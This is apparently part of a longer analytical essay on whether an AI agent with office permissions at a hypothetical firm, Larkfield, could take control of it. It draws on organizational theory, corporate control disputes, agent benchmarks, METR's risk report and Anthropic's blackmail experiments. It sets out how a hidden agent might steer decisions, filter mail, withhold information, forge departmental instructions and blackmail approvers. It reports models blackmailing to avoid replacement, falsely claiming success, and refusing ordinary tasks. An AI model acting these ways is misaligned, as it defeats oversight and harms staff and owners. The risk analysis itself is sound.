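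Computer scientists use the same reasoning to design groups of servers that keep working when some of them fail. A quorum is a group of servers that can act for the whole system. *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* defines a transversal as a set that has at least one member in every quorum, and resilience as the largest number of servers that can fail, whichever servers they are, and still leave some quorum untouched. Resilience is therefore one less than the size of the smallest transversal. Larkfield's smallest transversal has four members, so its resilience is three. Quorums must overlap with one another and recovery routes need not, but the formula holds in both cases.

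*The Sum of Its Parts* (2020) calls the same idea a "blocking set" and proves that a set that blocks every minimal quorum also blocks every larger one. An auditor therefore needs to check only the minimal quorums. For example, if the board and the bank form a minimal quorum, a usurper who blocks it also blocks the larger group made by adding the company's lawyer.

Overlap between the routes weakens them. Suppose Larkfield's finance director holds the cloud contract and also keeps the emergency credential. The servers route and the backups route then share a member, so disabling three members could be enough to block everything, and resilience falls to two. If the bank also refuses to act without the finance director's signature, the same person belongs to three routes. Disabling the finance director and one member of the law route would then be enough, and resilience falls to one. Three sensible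 appointments could create this overlap, and an organization chart wouldn't show it. San Francisco let something similar happen when every technical route to its network came to depend on Childs.

Adding people doesn't always enlarge the smallest blocking set. If a second engineer also gets an emergency credential, either engineer can rebuild the systems, but each still needs the backup administrator, so the smallest blocking set still has four members. The second engineer halves the number of four-member blocking sets, from 16 to eight, because the usurper can no longer close the backups route by disabling one engineer.

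More routes also increase the risk of impersonation, because anyone who can pass as the rightful owner can use them. The impersonation at M&S shows that this risk is real. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) models the ways into an online account with the same "and" and "or" connections. Requiring two proofs of identity together makes the account safer, but offering a recovery method as an alternative makes it only as safe as the weakest option. Owners therefore have to weigh the protection that extra routes give against being locked out against the openings they give impostors. Companies can reduce this conflict by requiring two independent members for each route, as Larkfield does.

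None of the nine abilities in the Larkfield agent's closure lets it dismiss a director, change the cloud contract, alter the separate backups or edit the public register. On this model, the agent closes none of the four routes, and the fourth premise fails for Larkfield as it stands.

That conclusion relies on several simplifications. The model treats each route as open or closed, but a bank might hesitate, and a court might take months while the agent did further damage. It also treats each route as sufficient for full recovery, but a court ruling on who the directors are doesn't by itself restore a server. The model's most important assumption is that the bank, the court and the staff would side with the board against the agent. Whether they would depends on why people recognize one claimant over another.

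### Control that nobody notices

A recovery route is useful only if somebody sees a reason to use it. Larkfield's directors won't call the bank about an agent they trust. A hidden agent might therefore never face a contest for control, because it could steer the company's decisions while everyone believed that people were making them. Larkfield's agent sorts all the company's mail, so it could influence which supplier's offer a buyer reads first or how soon a complaint reaches a manager. All four recovery routes would stay open but unused. One could fairly object that a definition of control that requires winning a contest leaves out the kind of control an intelligent agent would prefer.

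Hidden influence can last. At Barings, Nick Leeson concealed his trading for about two and a half years and eventually destroyed the bank. But he had to make the subsidiary look like an ordinary, profitable business, which limited what he could openly do with it.

*The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's 2021 article about states' secret operations against one another, explains why concealment has drawbacks. It defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system of rules and practices to turn the system against its owner, which covers spies inside institutions as well as hackers. Subversion needs few resources of the attacker's own because it uses the victim's, but it usually fails once the victim discovers it. A country can then arrest the spy, and a company can delete the virus or withdraw the agent's access rights.

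Maschmeyer argues that the need for secrecy limits how fast an operation works, how intense its effects are, and how much control the operator has over the system and the results. Improving one of these tends to worsen the others. For example, reaching more systems intensifies the effects but gives more people a chance to notice. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, spread far beyond its target, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it.

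He tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine from 2013, which included five major disruptive cyber operations, and concluded that these limits applied. Healey (2022) objected that the argument that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the operations can be useful in many settings, but tend to become less effective as the operator's goals become more important and urgent.

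Larkfield's agent would avoid some of these difficulties. The spies and hackers Maschmeyer describes have to find a weakness and get in unseen, which can take months, but Larkfield gave its agent access and an everyday reason to use it. The agent can also read every mailbox, so it might learn who was becoming suspicious. Maschmeyer's evidence about states is therefore only a partial guide to an agent that is already inside, and an agent unusually good at concealment would have even less difficulty.

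The agent would still have to hide the effects of what it did, which limits hidden control to results that people would accept as their own decisions or attribute to chance. If a buyer has three acceptable offers for pump seals, the agent could steer the buyer toward one of them without anyone finding the result odd, and it could do the same with hundreds of other small decisions. It couldn't have Larkfield stop making pumps, sell its factory or dismiss half its staff without employees and customers noticing, however carefully it hid the cause.

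Many small changes can add up to a large one. If the agent moved one percentage point of Larkfield's spending to a favoured supplier each month, no single month would look strange, but after two years the supplier would have gained 24 percentage points. By then the change would be obvious in the annual accounts, and the suppliers who had lost orders might have asked why. People get used to gradual change, so the drift might go further than the company's owners would like, but it would be slow and would leave more evidence the longer it went on.

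How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. If it needed only a modest share of the company's money or computing power, it might get that without facing an objection, and the owners would suffer a real loss whether or not this counted as control. If it needed the company to do something its people would reject, it would eventually have to act openly, and the recovery routes would matter again.

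The agent could also use the hidden period to prepare for an open contest, as Childs did, whether or not he planned to. Most of what kept San Francisco out of its network in July 2008 was in place before anyone demanded the passwords. Preparation risks discovery, because the people on each recovery route may notice that it no longer works. But discovery helps only if somebody acts on it. Childs's manager learned in May 2007 that the assistant couldn't get into the network. The manager worried that a confrontation would make Childs less productive, and hoped the project would finish before the problem became serious. He did not tell Childs to share the password until February 2008.

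## Formal authority, real authority and obedience

Each of Larkfield's recovery routes works only if people side with the board, so an agent they preferred to obey could keep its power without closing any route. Whom they would obey depends partly on formal authority, the recognized right to decide that comes from law, a charter or a contract. It also depends on real authority, which is effective influence over decisions, regardless of who has the right to make them. The same person often has both, and it may take a dispute to show which one people were responding to.

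### Why people follow orders

Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell telephone company from 1927 to 1948, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. In his view, people accept an order only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organization's purpose and their own interests. Walsh and Brady (2019), in *Chester Barnard revisited*, quote his surprise at "how generally orders are disobeyed" in even the best organizations.

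Barnard thought that companies function because each employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders that they follow without asking whether the sender has the right to give them. The zone is wide for people who get much more from the job than they give up for it, and narrow for those who are barely persuaded to stay.

At Larkfield, a message from the IT-help address asking staff to restart their laptops falls well inside the zone, but one telling the warehouse to stop shipping pumps does not. Barnard advised executives to explain any order that seems to contradict the organization's purpose, because people otherwise carry it out badly or not at all. An agent that asked Larkfield's staff to do something strange would also have to explain why, and the staff would then have an explanation to check.

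Critics reasonably object that Barnard neglects coercion, since bosses sometimes get their way by threatening people. But the Larkfield agent has little power to coerce people. It can't dismiss anyone or cut their pay. Its one real sanction is to change an employee's department in the HR records so that they lose access to systems they need, and the employee would probably go straight to a manager about it.

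Barnard's later views leave more room for an agent to have authority. By the end of his life he considered the emphasis on authority the great weakness of his book. In a 1956 letter he wrote that authority arises essentially from accepting responsibility, and that people often carry far more responsibility than any authority they could receive. Most offices have someone without a significant title who has looked after a task for so long that everyone does as they ask. An agent that had answered Larkfield's payroll queries reliably for nine months might acquire the same standing without anyone granting it.

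Michael Polanyi, whose work Barnard admired, thought that a chief could give direct orders to no more than three to five subordinates. He compared an authority trying to direct a large self-adjusting system to one man working a machine with thousands of levers. An AI agent is much less limited here, since it could write a separate message to each of Larkfield's 400 employees within minutes. But employees, unlike levers, can refuse, so each message would still have to fall within its reader's zone of indifference.

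### Power without rank

In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic tried to explain why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have more power than their positions suggest. He traced this power to their access to and control over people, information and "instrumentalities", roughly the equipment and facilities an organization needs for its work. A person's power also depends on their effort, interest, time in the organization, how central their position is, and how hard they would be to replace.

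Larkfield's agent does well on most of this list. Its access rights give it information and some control of equipment, and sorting the mail lets it influence who gets a manager's attention. Five departments depend on it, which puts it closer to the centre than most employees. The company could replace it with another vendor's model fairly quickly, but the new model wouldn't know which suppliers always invoice late or which manager never reads attachments. Replacing the agent would therefore be harder than it looks if staff had stopped keeping track of these details.

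Someone who passes information along can also filter it. *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) examined a gatekeeper who did this during an organization's innovative decision, and argued that uncertainty increases the scope for filtering. Larkfield's buyers have bought pump seals for years and would notice if the usual offers were missing. Directors choosing warehouse robots for the first time wouldn't know which offers to expect. The agent would therefore have the most influence over large, unfamiliar decisions, which directors also tend to examine most closely.

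None of this gives a gatekeeper the right to command anyone. A hospital attendant may make a doctor's day easier or harder, but can't close the hospital. The power also weakens when people find another way to get what the gatekeeper controls. A Larkfield director, for example, can always phone a supplier.

### When the manager does not know

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models mathematically how someone without the right to decide can still end up deciding. A principal has the formal authority, and a subordinate investigates and makes proposals. (Economists call the subordinate an "agent", a usage much older than AI agents.) The two face several projects that look alike at first. Some would do serious harm, so neither wants to choose without more information.

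The principal studies the projects and has probability *E* of learning what they are worth. If she succeeds, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. The subordinate has probability *e* of learning this too. If he knows and she doesn't, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither knows, no project goes ahead.

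| Case | *E* | *e* | Principal's view decides | Subordinate's view decides | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive principal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overloaded principal, well-informed subordinate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The subordinate decides one time in five in the first case and four times in five in the second. His permissions are the same in both, and the principal could still overrule him every time, so an audit of access rights would show no difference between the two cases.

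*E* and *e* also affect each other. The principal's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is her profit from her own favourite project and *g*(*E*) is what the checking costs her. The number *α* measures how well their interests match. It is the share of *B* that she can expect if his favourite goes ahead instead of hers. She does best by checking until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which happens when (1 − *αe*)*B* equals the marginal cost of checking. She therefore checks less if the subordinate is better informed or if she trusts his preferences more.

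Suppose the marginal cost is *B* × *E*. Her best choice is then *E* = 1 − *αe*. With *α* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, she sets *E* at 0.6, as in the table's first case. If the subordinate becomes better at his job and *e* rises to 0.9, she lowers *E* to 0.28, and his chance of deciding rises from 0.20 to 0.65. If she had kept checking as much as before, it would have risen only to 0.36.

This is how a good assistant gets more say, and the arrangement works well if the assistant is loyal. It is more dangerous if the principal has misjudged *α*, which Aghion and Tirole treat as known. Suppose the subordinate is a misaligned AI agent whose favourite projects are worth only 0.2 of *B* to the principal, but its record leads her to believe they are worth 0.8. The agent then decides nearly two times in three. If she knew the true value, she would set *E* at 0.82, and the agent would decide about one time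 in six.

The subordinate may also prefer to withhold information that would make the principal's checking easier. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he gains from sharing it only if *β*, the share of his own benefit that he can expect from her favourite project, is greater than *e*. A subordinate with *e* = 0.5 shares if *β* is above 0.5. At *e* = 0.9 he shares only if their interests match almost perfectly, because he would usually have got his way without her help. In this model, a more capable subordinate therefore has a stronger reason to withhold information if he wants something different from what she wants.

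Other common features of office life raise a subordinate's real authority. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one facing an urgent decision is more likely to approve a proposal without much study. Larkfield's agent sorts the mail, so it can affect how urgent a request has become by the time a manager sees it. Aghion and Tirole point out that a late proposal can arouse suspicion, since a subordinate who wants what the principal wants has no reason to delay. Larkfield's agent also works for five department heads. Aghion and Tirole think a subordinate with several superiors may be able to play them against one another, although superiors who disagree may also check more carefully or veto more often.

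The model is highly simplified. It assumes that each party learns either everything or nothing about the projects, and that the subordinate can't interfere with the principal's own research. At Larkfield, a manager would check the agent's advice against the ledger and the mailboxes, where the agent can enter invoices and file messages, so the manager's chance of learning the truth would depend partly on the agent.

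Larkfield could estimate the agent's real authority by counting how often managers overrule it, one of the measures that Aghion and Tirole suggest. They warn that the count needs correcting, because subordinates don't propose what they expect a superior to reject. A manager who accepted 98% of the agent's recommendations might be deferring to it, or the agent might have learned what that manager likes. To find out which, the company could have someone else study a sample of the decisions from scratch.

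Even at (1 − *E*)*e* = 0.81, the subordinate's power is limited because the principal may always overrule him. Aghion and Tirole also assume that when she does, her decision takes effect.

### Arm China, 2020 to 2022

That assumption failed at Arm China, a joint venture that sells the British company Arm's chip designs to Chinese customers. Arm had sold a majority stake in the venture to investors in 2018. Ye (2022) reports that Arm China tried to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, in 2020, citing conflicts of interest. SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century* says the board voted 7 to 1 to remove him and alleges that he had offered customers discounts if they invested in his own firm.

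Wu stayed and kept the company seal, a stamp that lets its holder bind a Chinese company to contracts. He also remained the joint venture's registered legal representative, the person the authorities recognize as acting for it. He hired security staff who kept Arm's executives and the joint venture's directors off the premises, according to reports relayed in eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*. Arm couldn't audit the business, and the dispute hindered its plan to list on a stock market.

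The arrangement lasted about two years. On 28 April 2022 the Shenzhen market regulator received a filing that named Liu Renchen as the new legal representative. The next day Arm (2022) and its fellow shareholders SoftBank and Hopu announced that the board had voted unanimously to appoint Liu and Eric Chen as joint chief executives, and that the authorities had accepted Liu's registration. Pan wrote that the drama had ended with the apparent help of the Chinese government.

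Wu disputed all of this, telling Yicai Global that no board meeting had taken place and no such resolution had passed (*Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On*). He also published a letter of support that 430 employees had apparently signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. But the authorities had by then issued Liu a new seal and business licence, so Wu's possession of the other seal no longer determined who could sign for the company. ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* reports that he was still refusing to leave the following week.

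Wu had part of the formal authority himself, so this was not quite a win for real authority over formal authority. The board had the right to dismiss him, but the seal and the registration gave him the legal power to act for the company, and for two years those rights conflicted. He used that conflict well, and he also had guards and the support of at least some staff. The change in April 2022 was to the registration, since the board had already voted against him once to no effect.

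After his dismissal, Wu kept hold of Arm China for two years against its owners' wishes, which is as close to organization-wide control as any case so far. Those owners, Arm, SoftBank and Hopu, are far better equipped for such a fight than the owners of a pump maker. But Wu depended on things that access rights don't provide, including his status as the company's legal representative. An agent with every password at Arm China wouldn't have had that status, and the Shenzhen regulator would have had no reason to treat it as if it did.

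The only public source for the 7 to 1 vote is a trade publication. The parties disagreed about whether the second vote took place, and nobody outside the company can say how freely the 430 employees signed.

### OpenAI, November 2023

Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. Unlike Wu, Altman didn't dispute the board's right to remove him or hold any stamp that the directors needed.

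The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She tried to bring Altman back, and after two days they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board could appoint whomever it liked, but neither appointee would simply carry on without Altman.

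By Monday, staff had written to the four remaining directors, demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman (Milmo and Montgomery, *We will all quit unless Altman is reinstated, warn OpenAI staff*). About 500 employees signed the letter at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts the number at 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal and now said he regretted it, which left three directors resisting the demands.

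Investors were also pressing for Altman's return. According to The Peak, Microsoft, the largest of them, had offered to hire him and Brockman to lead a new research team, and the employees were threatening to follow them. On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to come back.

Barnard's theory readily explains this. The board's order lay far outside the zone of indifference of nearly everyone it affected, and an employee who rejects an order can always quit. Microsoft's offer made quitting much easier. The directors could have insisted on their rights and kept control, but the company would have had about 23 employees left and been worth very little to anyone.

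The signatures don't show why people signed. Loyalty to Altman, worry about the company's future and the value of their own shares were all reasons to sign, and once most colleagues had signed, it took some courage not to. The staff never had to carry out their threat, but the board believed it enough to reverse its decision.

Employee support was much less decisive at Arm China, where Wu also had a letter of support from staff. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI's main asset was its employees, whom a rival was ready to hire, while Arm China sold designs that belonged to Arm, so its staff couldn't take the business with them if they left.

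Both cases show a weakness in the list of four recovery routes at Larkfield, which leaves out the workforce. A board that recovered its bank account and servers would still need people to come to work. An agent could benefit from this if employees wanted to keep it badly enough to threaten to leave. That seems unlikely if they could see that the agent had taken over, but less so if it had made their jobs easier and its removal looked like a mistake by remote directors. The agent would need their loyalty during an open dispute, though, and its access rights could only give it the chance to earn that.

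### Instructions in someone else's name

An agent that people won't obey may still get them to follow instructions that seem to come from an executive. It can do this without holding any rank and sometimes without access to the organization's systems.

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that claimed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected fraud. The employee stopped doubting after a video call, because the people on it looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, all of them were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it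 was the victim and said that the criminals had not compromised its internal systems.

The order worked because it was the kind of thing a finance employee expects to do for a finance chief. The request for secrecy gave the employee a reason not to mention the order to anyone, and no second person had to approve it. The fraud ended when the employee first spoke to someone who knew what the real executive wanted.

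Larger aims require more people, and any of them may check an instruction with its supposed sender. If each recipient of a false instruction has a 10% chance of checking, a fraud with one recipient goes unchecked 90% of the time. With ten recipients the chance falls to 35%, and with 50 it is about 0.5%. These figures assume that each person decides independently. The fraud would be discovered sooner if colleagues talked to each other, and later if each assumed that somebody else had checked.

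An agent inside the company has advantages that the Arup criminals lacked. Larkfield's agent can read how the finance director writes and see in her calendar when she will be on a plane. It can't send messages under her name, but it can write from the accounts, HR and IT-help addresses, which staff are used to obeying in small matters. It can also file away a worried reply before anyone reads it. Each of these advantages makes a check by email less likely to succeed, but none of them affects a check by phone or in person.

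People also keep the authority that an agent borrows from them. When Larkfield's staff follow an instruction forged in the finance director's name, they are deferring to her, and she can stop them by saying she never sent it. The agent can ask only for what they believe she might want, so it could hardly use her name to order them to ignore her.

### What the five grants supply

| Source of authority | Larkfield's grants | What the agent has or lacks |
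|---|---|---|
| Knowing what managers don't | Supply it | Mailboxes, ledger, personnel records, requests and server logs |
| Influence over who reaches whom | Supply it | Sorting mail, assigning requests, changing line managers |
| Control of equipment | Supply part of it | Standard server changes, but no power over the backups |
| Standing earned by doing the work | Supply the opportunity | Nine months of routine tasks in five departments |
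| The name of a department or executive | Help to imitate it | Shared addresses, and knowledge of how executives write |
| Power to reward and punish | Almost entirely leave it out | No control of pay or dismissals |
| Legal power to act for the company | Leave it out | No directorship, registration or bank mandate |
| People who will refuse to work for anyone else | Leave it out | No claim on anyone's loyalty |

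The agent has the most control when nobody objects. Its knowledge and its place in the flow of work could give it a large share of Larkfield's everyday decisions, and much of that share would come from managers who had good reasons to stop checking. The Arm China and OpenAI cases suggest that the outcome of an open dispute depends on legal recognition and on what the staff will do, and the grants cover neither. The fourth premise therefore still fails for Larkfield. That conclusion would be less secure at a company that had automated most of its jobs, since fewer people there could refuse to obey the agent.

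However, the agent could gain formal authority one approval at a time, much as it gained its five grants. A director who has approved the agent's advice for a year might also approve its suggestion that it release small payments to the bank without a clerk. Aghion and Tirole predict that principals hand over formal authority mainly to subordinates they trust and for decisions that matter little to the principals. This case fits both conditions, since the director has come to trust the agent and the payments are small.

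Some forms of authority would be harder for the agent to obtain. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so the agent could not sit on the board of a Delaware company. A bank mandate is easier to obtain, but it is also easier to lose because the directors who signed it can cancel it. Wu could resist his directors because outsiders recognized his seal and registration without asking the board. Before Larkfield's directors sign anything on the agent's behalf, they should ask whether the bank, or anyone else outside the company, would still honour it if the directors later changed their minds.

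## What AI agents have shown they can and will do

The fifth premise is that an agent in this position would be both able and disposed to combine its powers. These are separate claims, since an agent might be able to redirect Larkfield's payments and never try, or might try and edit the wrong supplier's record by mistake. Disposition here means only how an agent tends to act in a given situation, regardless of what goes on inside it. Most of the evidence about ability comes from agents doing office work in simulated companies, while most of the evidence about disposition comes from staged dilemmas, along with some incidents in real use.

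### Office work in simulated companies

TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024, was an early test of this kind. It simulated a software startup and gave agents 175 tasks to do through a web browser, a command line and code. Many later tests connect agents directly to business systems and check whether the right records changed.

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,150 tasks in eight areas, including email, HR and IT tickets. Some were hybrid tasks that crossed several systems. In one example, an agent had to attach the right help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. It gave the article a label that company policy didn't allow, and never sent the email because it didn't look up the address. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of all the tasks. Top models completed just over half of the email tasks, but scores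 fell to 28.5% on IT tickets and 30.7% on hybrid tasks.

Newer models do better on the same test, but by less than one might expect. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version. Its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led in July 2026, completing 51% of the tasks. The model passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts as completed only if every check passes. In December 2026 the company's *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page still ranked it first, at 51.1%, although newer models had taken the test.

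Scores have risen much faster on AutomationBench, a test that the software company Zapier based on workflows its customers had found hard to automate. The agent gets one instruction and has to navigate 47 simulated apps on its own. In one task, it is told to record a sale to Meridian Corp and finds three companies with nearly the same name, some out-of-date exchange rates, and an email with instructions on whom to notify. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) introduced the test in April, when the best model completed 9.9% of the tasks. By November, the best score in each business function ranged from 39% to 68%, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*.

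That jump probably overstates the improvement. Shepard and Salimans had made tasks harder when they were too easy for the models of the time, so the first scores were low partly by design. Zapier also revises the test, and scores from different versions may not be strictly comparable. Even so, a rise this large in seven months makes it unwise to treat any current failure rate as a lasting limit.

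The two tests cover most of the functions in which Larkfield's agent holds grants. The AutomationBench column gives the highest score any model got in each function.

| Larkfield's function | EnterpriseOps-Gym, July 2026 | AutomationBench, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 58% | No separate score |
| Finance | No separate score | 60% |
| HR | 26% | 39% |
| Ticketing | 28% (IT service) | 46% (customer support) |
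| Infrastructure | Partly within IT service | No separate score |

Agents perform worst at HR on both tests. At Larkfield, edits to HR records determine which systems each employee can use, so agents are least reliable with the records that affect the most people.

Other tests give very different figures. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) kept each of its 420 tasks within one business function, such as finding the head of a department and switching on that person's out-of-office message. Half of the 124 configurations tested passed at least 67.9% of the tasks, and the best passed 76.4%. Sixteen systems scored between 64% and 84% on the 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026). *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt its tasks from real workplace sessions, and the best configuration scored 0.663 out of 1. Email proved hard in *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and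 colleagues, 2026), where the best configuration passed only 33.5% of 206 scenarios. The best scores range from a third to more than four fifths, so the choice of tasks and the strictness of the marking clearly matter a great deal, and no single figure measures how good agents are at office work.

### How agents fail

Agents rarely fail because they can't operate the software. In the best EmailBench configuration, 99.7% of the agent's calls to the email system ran without a visible error, but the agent still failed two thirds of the scenarios. It sent valid commands that together didn't do what the user had asked for.

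Planning seems to be the larger problem. When Malay and colleagues gave agents a plan written by a human expert, success rose by 14 to 35 percentage points. Adding irrelevant tools made almost no difference. A dishonest employee might therefore be able to misuse Larkfield's grants by supplying the plan that the agent would struggle to make for itself.

Agents also misjudge whether they have succeeded. In the April tests on AutomationBench, Claude Opus declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A manager who relies on an agent's own reports would miss most of these failures. But an agent trying to conceal something would have the same difficulty, and might believe it had hidden a notice that was still in the employee's inbox.

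Thirty of the tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym were impossible, because a policy forbade them or the necessary tool was missing. The best model refused without changing anything only 53.9% of the time. An agent that starts a plan it can't finish leaves evidence of the attempt.

Splitting work among several agents causes additional failures. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which 11 agents in six departments each had their own credentials and could use only their own department's systems. For anything else, an agent had to ask another agent. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks. On workflows with several stages, it completed 78% of the stages but only half of the workflows, because one bad handover could ruin the rest of the workflow.

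Agents often forgot to delegate a step, or delegated it without the document the next agent needed. Some sent email under the wrong identity. When they couldn't find an existing incident record, they sometimes created a new one, which left the company with a false record. These weaknesses give a company some temporary protection against takeover. Five separate agents at Larkfield would be clumsier than one agent with all five grants, even if they all ran on the same model and had the same aims.

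### From office tasks to a hidden plan

Office benchmarks may understate what a misaligned agent could do. Each task has one correct result, while an agent seeking money or influence could choose whichever route looked easiest and ignore the company's rules. In November 2026 the leading model on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* met 94% of the task objectives, but scored only 79.3% after accounting for guardrail violations, such as emailing the wrong people. Careless violations could expose a misaligned agent, so the 94% figure may overstate what it could achieve.

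Some low scores also reflect refusals rather than lack of skill. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.1, a second model had to step in on about 40% of these ordinary office tasks because a safety filter refused part of the work.

However, the benchmarks leave out most of what makes a takeover hard. Someone else sets the agent's goal, the simulated company resets after each task, and nobody is looking for a hostile agent. A dishonest agent would also usually have fewer chances to retry than an honest one, because it could try again only if nobody noticed the failure.

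A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent succeeds at a step with probability *s* on each attempt, and each failure exposes it with probability *d*. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody catches it, its chance of completing the step is

*s* / (*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)).

For a plan with six such steps, the chance is that number to the sixth power:

| Success per attempt | Each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the agent | Each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the agent |
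|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 9% |
| 80% | 86% | 49% |

Even an agent that fails half the time would therefore have better than even odds if its failures seldom attracted attention. If the company investigated half of them, the odds would be about one in eleven. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that no one notices successful steps and that the steps don't affect one another. But the results suggest that how well an agent avoids notice, and how readily the company investigates odd failures, could matter as much as the agent's skill at office work.

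### METR's assessment of four AI developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* came closer to testing stealth. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored its agents. METR then asked which harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

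METR judged that rogue deployments wouldn't yet be highly robust, meaning that the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down (*Progress Report*, 2026). Controlling an organization requires keeping power when people object, so by METR's account the agents lacked the ability that the fourth premise depends on.

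On software projects where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting a program or finding security flaws, the agents completed work that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on tasks that called for strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. Taking over Larkfield would require all three. The agent would have to work out which of its permissions mattered, keep its changes from looking odd, and anticipate what the directors would do once they became suspicious.

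Larkfield is an easier target than an AI developer. It has fewer engineers and probably nobody whose job is to look for a hostile agent, so the weaknesses in stealth and strategy that METR found in agents might matter less there. The finding also dates from early 2026, before METR's August report of coordination among supposedly isolated agents. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, which should show whether agents have become as good at stealth and strategy as they are at programming.

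METR discloses several limits on its independence. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to release its private information, and they could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still stands by its conclusions. A company with especially alarming agents would have had a reason to withdraw, but none of the four did, so withdrawals seem not to have affected the result.

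### Blackmail from a mailbox

The best-known experiment on what AI agents are disposed to do is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. It grew out of a test of Claude Opus 4, and Willison's piece of the same name quotes the original description of that test. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

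The later study put 16 models from several developers to work in fictional companies, with an executive as the blackmail target. According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reprints the study's highlights, each model had a harmless business goal and access to sensitive information, and could send email without approval. The researchers then threatened to replace the model or changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against the company at least some of the time when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models, with Claude Opus 4 at the top of that range.

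These models had two permissions, to read email and to send it. Reading lets an agent learn a secret, and sending lets it write to the person concerned. An agent needs both to put pressure on that person, who must also be able to give it something that serves its goal. This is composition in the sense used so far, except that the new power is over a person instead of a computer system.

Larkfield's agent already has both permissions, since it can read every mailbox and send email from its own address. None of the nine rules used to compute its closure covers threats. Its sanctions also looked weak because they included only actions it could take through the company's software, such as moving an employee to another department. Blackmail would be a much stronger sanction against anyone with something to hide.

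Adding a rule for blackmail matters most in the setting that looked safest, where people outside the agent's reach approve every request. The agent can't file these people's mail, but it can still read it. If it blackmailed one of them into approving its requests, it would regain approved tickets and the four abilities that depend on them. Larkfield could make this harder by requiring two approvers for important changes. Limiting the agent to shared mailboxes would make the problem easier to avoid altogether.

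Blackmail is a risky way to gain control, though, because an agent that makes a threat reveals to its target that it has turned against the company. The target can refuse, keep the email as proof and phone a director. The directors would then have a reason to use the company's recovery routes.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning they never blackmailed anyone (quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the original behaviour and the training that followed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company mainly blames the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

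A perfect score could mean that the models had learned to pass only this test. Anthropic deliberately made some of its training examples unlike the test. In these, the user, not the AI, faced an ethically ambiguous situation and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. If these examples stopped the blackmail, the models must have learned something more general than "don't blackmail executives". But Anthropic designed the training, ran the test and reported the result, so outside confirmation would be useful.

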